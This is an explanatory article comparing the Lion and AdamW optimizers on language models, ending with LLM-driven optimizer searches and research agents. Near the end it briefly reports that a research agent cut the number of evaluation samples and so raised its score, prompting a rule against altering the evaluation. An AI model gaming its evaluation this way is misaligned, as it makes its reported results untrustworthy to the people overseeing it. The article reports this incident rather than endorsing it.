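AdamW has the lower loss in nine of the 12 cases, Lion in two, and they tie in one. To convert differences in loss into speedups, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's results and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. They estimated that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW. For example, the 520-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.965 with Lion after 42 billion tokens. By linear interpolation between its neighbouring results, AdamW would reach that loss after just under 40 billion, about 5% fewer.

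Wen and colleagues also write that Lion's disadvantage grows with model size, but their evidence for this is weak. The largest gap in the table, 0.023, is for the smallest model, and most of the others are close to the 0.003 that the team treated as too small to matter during tuning. They did not test Lion on their largest models, which had 1.2 billion weights. The table supports the simpler conclusion that Lion and a well-tuned AdamW are nearly equal per token on language models of up to half a billion weights. Where Lion also runs a few per cent more steps per second, as Google found, the two may take equally long to train.

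### Does Lion need large batches?

Taking the sign of a gradient makes noise more harmful. Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 1 and the random error in one batch has a standard deviation of 3. The sign of that batch's gradient is then right about 63% of the time. With a batch eight times as large, the standard deviation falls to about 1.06 and the sign is right about 83% of the time. Momentum averages away some of the noise for both optimizers, but only AdamW shortens its steps when noise dominates.

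Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared Lion with AdamW at different batch sizes. The three researchers, at the Swiss university EPFL, trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours for the study. On a model of 124 million weights with batches of 16,000 tokens, Lion was clearly worse than AdamW. With batches of 131,000 tokens, it beat AdamW in short training runs but lost in long ones. With batches of 262,000 tokens, it was level with AdamW or slightly ahead, even after training on 16.8 billion tokens. Google's small language tests, in which Lion did well, also used batches of 262,000 tokens.

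Two other changes helped Lion at the middle batch size, where it looked worse than AdamW under AdamW's usual warmup and weight decay. Training normally starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Lengthening the warmup from 2,000 steps to 8,000 put Lion ahead of the AdamW baseline in the long run. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 put it ahead in all but the longest runs, although AdamW improved with that change too.

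Semenov and colleagues found that Lion lost this advantage on a larger model, falling behind AdamW at 720 million weights and batches of 1 million tokens. Lion also did much worse than AdamW in the longest run of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. For that comparison, though, the team deliberately reused settings tuned on a smaller model.

Wen and colleagues say that the learning rates in the 720-million-weight test, 0.001 to 0.002, were too low and that some were never tuned at that size. But low rates would have hurt AdamW more than Lion, since in their own tests at 520 million weights the best learning rate was 0.004 for AdamW and 0.001 for Lion. The two groups also used different versions of Lion. Semenov and colleagues report that Lion worked best when the old momentum made up 99% of the blend whose sign it takes, while Wen and colleagues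 settled on 90%, Google's default. The 90% setting gives a new gradient ten times as much influence on the step, which may account for part of the disagreement.

Wen and colleagues varied the batch size while keeping the amount of data and the other settings fixed, so their tuning records provide another test of Google's claim. The table shows the final losses for two of their six cases, one of which is evidence for the claim and the other evidence against it.

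| Tokens per batch | 130 million weights, 8× data: AdamW | Lion | 520 million weights, 1× data: AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 3.264 | 3.252 | failed | 3.108 |
| 1 million | 3.262 | 3.260 | 3.110 | 3.117 |
| 2 million | 3.286 | 3.287 | 3.169 | 3.151 |
| 4 million | 3.328 | 3.342 | 3.302 | 3.252 |

With the larger model, Lion went from slightly behind AdamW at a batch size of 1 million tokens to well ahead at 4 million, as Google would predict. With the smaller model, it started ahead and ended behind. The other four cases showed no growing advantage. In all six, Lion did best at the smallest batch size listed, half a million tokens. The learning rate stayed the same as the batches grew, so retuning it might change the results.

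Google's claim that larger batches favour Lion therefore holds up well at small batch sizes, because Lion needs batches large enough to make the signs of its updates reliable. Above a few hundred thousand tokens per batch, the language tests don't consistently show that increasing the batch size further favours Lion.

Google's other practical claim, that Lion tolerates poorly chosen settings better than AdamW, has held up less well. Google based it on a grid of learning rates and weight decays for ViT-B/16. In language models, Schlotthauer and colleagues found Lion especially sensitive to the learning rate. Semenov and colleagues had to halve Lion's learning rate when they moved from 124 to 210 million weights, but could leave AdamW's unchanged. In Wen and colleagues' smallest test, doubling the best learning rate raised AdamW's loss from 3.529 to 3.538 but made Lion's run fail.

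### Why images and text give different answers

An ImageNet run in Google's tests typically passed over the same 1.3 million pictures 300 times. A network can memorise much of such a dataset, so one optimizer can beat another by producing a model that does better on new pictures, even if it fits the training pictures less well. Lion did this on ViT-B/16. Most language models are trained on each passage only once or a few times and have little chance to memorise it. Wen and colleagues found that training loss and held-out loss followed roughly the same course for all their optimizers, so none could gain this kind of advantage.

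Google's image results fit this explanation. Altering the training pictures, which also makes memorising harder, shrank Lion's gain, and so did adding data. On ViT-B/16, the gain fell from 1.96 points with ordinary ImageNet pictures to 0.33 after pre-training on a collection ten times larger. But the larger ViT-L/16 still gained 0.78 points after pre-training on JFT, so memorising cannot fully explain the gain. Lion also did not get the best results when Schlotthauer and colleagues made five passes over the same text, though five passes are far fewer than 300.

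The outside comparisons described here all used language models. They give good reason to doubt that Lion speeds up language training, but they don't contradict Google's results on images, where the evidence for Lion was always stronger.

### The newer competition

Muon, SOAP and other matrix-based optimizers are now more serious rivals to AdamW than Lion is. In Wen and colleagues' tests on models of up to 520 million weights, AdamW needed about 1.3 times as much data as these optimizers to reach the same loss. Lion and other optimizers that handle each weight separately performed similarly to AdamW. When the 520-million-weight model was trained on eight times the standard amount of data, its final loss was 2.900 with Muon, 2.899 with SOAP, 2.913 with AdamW and 2.915 with Lion.

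This lead also shrinks with model size. At 1.2 billion weights, the speedup of Muon and SOAP was only about 1.1 times, no better than that of NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but averaged slightly lower on downstream tests, at 66.98% against 67.15%. Wen and colleagues extrapolate that at 7 billion weights and the standard amount of data, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW, with a loss of about 2.573 against 2.571. This gap is smaller than the typical error of either fitted formula, so the forecast is effectively a tie.

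Batch size also affects how these optimizers rank. Semenov and colleagues used smaller batches in most of their tests and ranked AdEMAMix and MARS, two other modifications of AdamW, above Muon. Wen and colleagues think these two benefit from how they average out noise, which matters most when batches are small.

Muon also weakens the case for using Lion to save memory, because it offers most of the same saving when training a large language model and has beaten AdamW on loss in models of up to 1.2 billion weights. Like Lion, it stores one running average per weight for the matrices inside a transformer, which hold most of a large model's weights. It keeps AdamW's two averages only for the remaining parts, such as the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back.

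## Use in practice and later automated searches

Chen and colleagues report that Google uses Lion to train the model that predicts whether people will click on a search advertisement. They give no figures and don't name the optimizer that Lion replaced. Google presumably tested Lion before using it on such a profitable system, but outsiders can't tell whether the benefit was accuracy, memory or speed.

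### A trillion tokens with Lion

The start-up MosaicML, now part of Databricks, chose Lion over AdamW for MPT-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights that it released in May 2023, three months after Google's paper. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* attributes the choice to Lion's stable update sizes and to its halving of the memory needed for the optimizer's stored averages. Training on 1 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 440 GPUs and cost about $200,000. The run needed no human intervention and had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can ruin a long training job.

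MosaicML trained MPT-7B on more than three times as many tokens as Google used for its largest language model trained with Lion. In MosaicML's tests, MPT-7B matched LLaMA-7B, which Meta had trained on the same number of tokens with AdamW, and each model scored highest on six of 12 tasks. This is consistent with later controlled tests, in which the two optimizers performed almost equally, but the models also differed in data and design, and MosaicML published no AdamW run of its own model. The company had also changed how the network tracks word order and found that this reduced spikes, so Lion was not solely responsible for the smooth training.

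The memory saving can hardly have mattered in the main run. At four bytes per weight, AdamW's second average would have taken about 27 gigabytes. Divided evenly among 440 GPUs, that is about 60 megabytes per GPU, and each GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory. The saving matters more to someone who adapts the finished model on a single machine with eight GPUs, where Lion saves more than 3 gigabytes per GPU.

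Adoption is better evidence that an optimizer is safe to use than that it is the best one available. MPT-7B shows that Lion can train a model with several billion weights for a long time without trouble, but it does not show how AdamW would have performed on the same data. A team's decision not to use Lion is also weak evidence against it, because a team with well-tested AdamW settings may not want to retune.

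Muon, a human-designed optimizer, had to overcome the same reluctance. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024, and within a year the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. Moonshot added a step to stop some of the network's internal values from growing too large. It probably expected a clear benefit from Muon, since it did this extra work for such an expensive run.

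### Automated searches before Lion

PowerSign and AddSign, which scored below AdamW in Google's test, came from a 2017 project at Google led by Irwan Bello. A neural network assembled short formulas from ready-made parts, such as the gradient, the momentum and their signs. It learned by trial and error, with a higher reward for formulas that trained a small image network well. In its basic form, PowerSign is

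$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\, g$$

PowerSign multiplies the plain gradient descent step by about 2.7 when the gradient and momentum have the same sign, and divides it by the same factor when they disagree. AddSign doubles the step in the first case and skips it in the second. Under both rules, the step still grows with the gradient, which is the main weakness of plain gradient descent and may explain their poor results on vision transformers. Chen and colleagues blame the search space, because researchers fixed the ingredients and limited the length of the formulas to keep such searches manageable.

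*AutoML-Zero* (2020), the forerunner of the Lion project, searched for the whole learning algorithm. This left so much to discover that it could handle only toy tasks, and the algorithms it found were useful only as demonstrations.

VeLO, which another Google team published in 2022, is a neural network rather than a formula. It reads a model's gradients and other statistics and outputs the changes to the model's weights. The search adjusted VeLO's weights until it trained other models well. Goldie and colleagues note that work of this kind can take thousands of TPU-months, whereas the search for Lion took about 100, though on an early generation of chips. Chen and colleagues argue that such optimizers struggle with large models and long training runs because their developers usually train them on a limited number of small tasks. These optimizers are also hard to inspect, and nobody can tidy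 up a neural network by hand as Google's researchers did with the program behind Lion.

### Language models as the source of edits

The search for Lion changed its programs at random, and most of the new programs duplicated earlier ones. A language model can instead use the current program and the scores of earlier attempts to rewrite several lines together.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a collection of programs, shows a language model some of the better ones with their scores, and asks for an improved version. It then runs and scores the new program, which may serve as an example in a later round. This cycle resembles the search that found Lion, except that a language model makes the edits. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to many problems and improved on several. It also found a faster version of a routine used to train Gemini, Google's main language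 model, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

A search with better proposals needs fewer trials, which could reduce overfitting to tiny tasks by leaving more computing time for each trial. With the computing time of one run of the Lion search, a search that tested only 100 candidates could give each one 72 hours on a chip instead of 20 minutes.

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, Goldie and colleagues found that language models propose effective algorithms only if the search starts from a good one. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared 12 versions of a search driven by language models on five tasks, none of which involved optimizers. No version was best throughout, and the proposals tended to become more alike as a search went on. The quality of the early programs helped to predict the final result.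 The researchers therefore spent part of the budget on many independent attempts and refined only the best. This improved three widely used search systems by 2 to 21%. Google used restarts in its search for Lion for a similar reason.

### What recent searches have found

Random evolution has also become cheap enough for one person to try. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved 50 optimizers over 50 generations in 13 hours on a single GPU. Each trial lasted 500 training steps on small image tasks. The winner combines two familiar rules:

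$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(0.73\,\text{sign}(g) + 3.63\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}\right)$$

The second term is Adam's, and it dominates when gradients keep pointing the same way. When gradients mostly cancel out and Adam's ratio falls to, say, 0.1, the sign term is twice as large. The new rule scored 2.6% higher than Adam on a measure based mainly on accuracy, but it used a learning-rate schedule chosen by the search, while the paper reports no tuning of Adam and no comparison with Lion. Marfinetz sees the return of the sign operation as independent support for Lion's approach, but the support is weak because the search had only seven building blocks and the sign of the gradient was one of them.

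Language-model agents can now run such experiments with less supervision. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, asked an agent to improve Muon. Muon uses less memory than AdamW because it stores only one average per weight, and they wondered whether the saved memory could be used to get better results. The agent worked for more than 20 hours without human help and ran over 40 experiments on a model of 124 million weights, changing one thing at a time.

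The agent's method lowered Muon's perplexity by about 5%. About 3% came from rescaling the momentum before Muon's matrix step, and about 2% came from adding weight decay. Weight decay was already standard, and it helped here because the Muon code given to the agent lacked it. The agent also found three recent papers that rescale Muon's updates differently, and tested two of those methods against its own. Zimmer and colleagues don't claim that the result is new. More impressively, the agent questioned the premise of its task and found a version that lowered perplexity by 4.8%, nearly as much, without the extra memory.

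Automated search has less to gain when it starts from a stronger optimizer. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, gave their system, Arbor, a Muon optimizer that people had already tuned for a public speed contest. Arbor keeps a branching record of ideas and results, and uses it to decide what to try next. In a run limited to 48 hours, it cut the steps needed to reach a target loss by 2.6%, from 3,325 to 3,237.5 (the average of two fresh runs). The coding agent Claude Code achieved a 1.1% cut with the same limit, and Codex found no improvement. Of the 26 ideas in Arbor's record, 13 looked better than the baseline during the search, but only two passed the further test for adoption.

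Agents given a wider choice often look beyond the optimizer. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine agents that could change any part of a small language model's training program and test it in five-minute trials. Starting from a program the agents had already improved, the team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. One of the seven was only a fresh measurement of the starting program to allow for random variation. Together, the changes reduced the error by about 0.5%. They included a different order of operations inside the network, new starting values for some weights and a new final learning rate, but no new update rule.

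In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) report a far larger gain. They asked several agent systems to reduce the number of weight updates that a model of about 50 million weights needs to reach a set quality. AutoScientists did best, cutting the number from 761 to 267. A conventional method that could adjust only a fixed list of settings reached only 753. Most of the saving therefore came from changes to the program, although these could involve the network as well as the optimizer. A simple method, which tries one change at a time and keeps whatever helps, reached 295 and ranked second across the benchmark's nine goals.

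The searches judged programs on training runs of at most ten minutes, which limited what they found. When Chen, Ge and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for an hour, most led the original program for much of that time, but all six finished behind it, partly because some had schedules that reduced the learning rate almost to zero within half an hour. The ideas from the earlier searches held up better. A new search that could draw on them and train for an hour produced a model of the same size with about 2% lower error than the original. Google had the same difficulty with the Lion search, where programs overfitted to the small tasks used in the search.

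### From Lion to automated research

Lion partly supports the idea that machines can do research, because software found a useful rule that specialists had missed, although its parts were familiar. Even just matching AdamW's performance is an achievement for an optimizer that stores half as much optimizer state.

However, the problem suited automation unusually well because a single number measured success and each trial took little compute. Many research problems, especially deciding which question to ask, have no such score. People also set the search space, picked the winning program and simplified it.

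Lion's advantage over AdamW also shrank when independent researchers tested it on language models. The same happened to optimizers designed by people, so the result is weak evidence about machine discovery in particular.

Newer agents have also taken over some of the work that people did for Lion. The agent that improved Muon chose its own experiments, separated the effects of its changes, read rival papers and simplified its method. But people still supplied the question, the code and the measure of success, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these choices shape which ideas an agent can discover. In another of their tasks, designing a language model's training program, Arbor detected that small adjustments no longer improved results but could not produce the larger change it needed. To protect the measure of success, Zimmer and colleagues added a rule against altering the evaluation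 after an agent reduced the number of test samples to save time, which happened to improve its score.

The computation needed to check a result may prove a more lasting obstacle than a shortage of ideas. Zimmer and colleagues point to Aletheia, an AI agent that solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with minimal human intervention. A correct proof stays correct wherever anyone uses it. AlphaEvolve's faster routine for Gemini was also fairly easy to check, since it had to do the same calculation in less time. But an optimizer that outperforms its rivals on a model with 100 million weights may do worse than them on one with 100 billion, and only an expensive training run can show whether it does. Better proposals reduce the number of these runs but don't make each run less expensive.

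Despite this obstacle, AI already contributes to new models at Google DeepMind, according to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its head since August, in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports that he linked Gemini's recent gains and faster releases to progress in recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI helps to write code, design experiments and analyse results for the next model, which can then help with the one after it. He also said that Google would not remove human oversight completely.

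Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the size of this effect. He also said that designing its own chips and building its own data centres helps Google to compete, so AI's help is only one possible reason for the faster pace. His remark is general and his company is competing for customers, so it is weak evidence that the effect is large.
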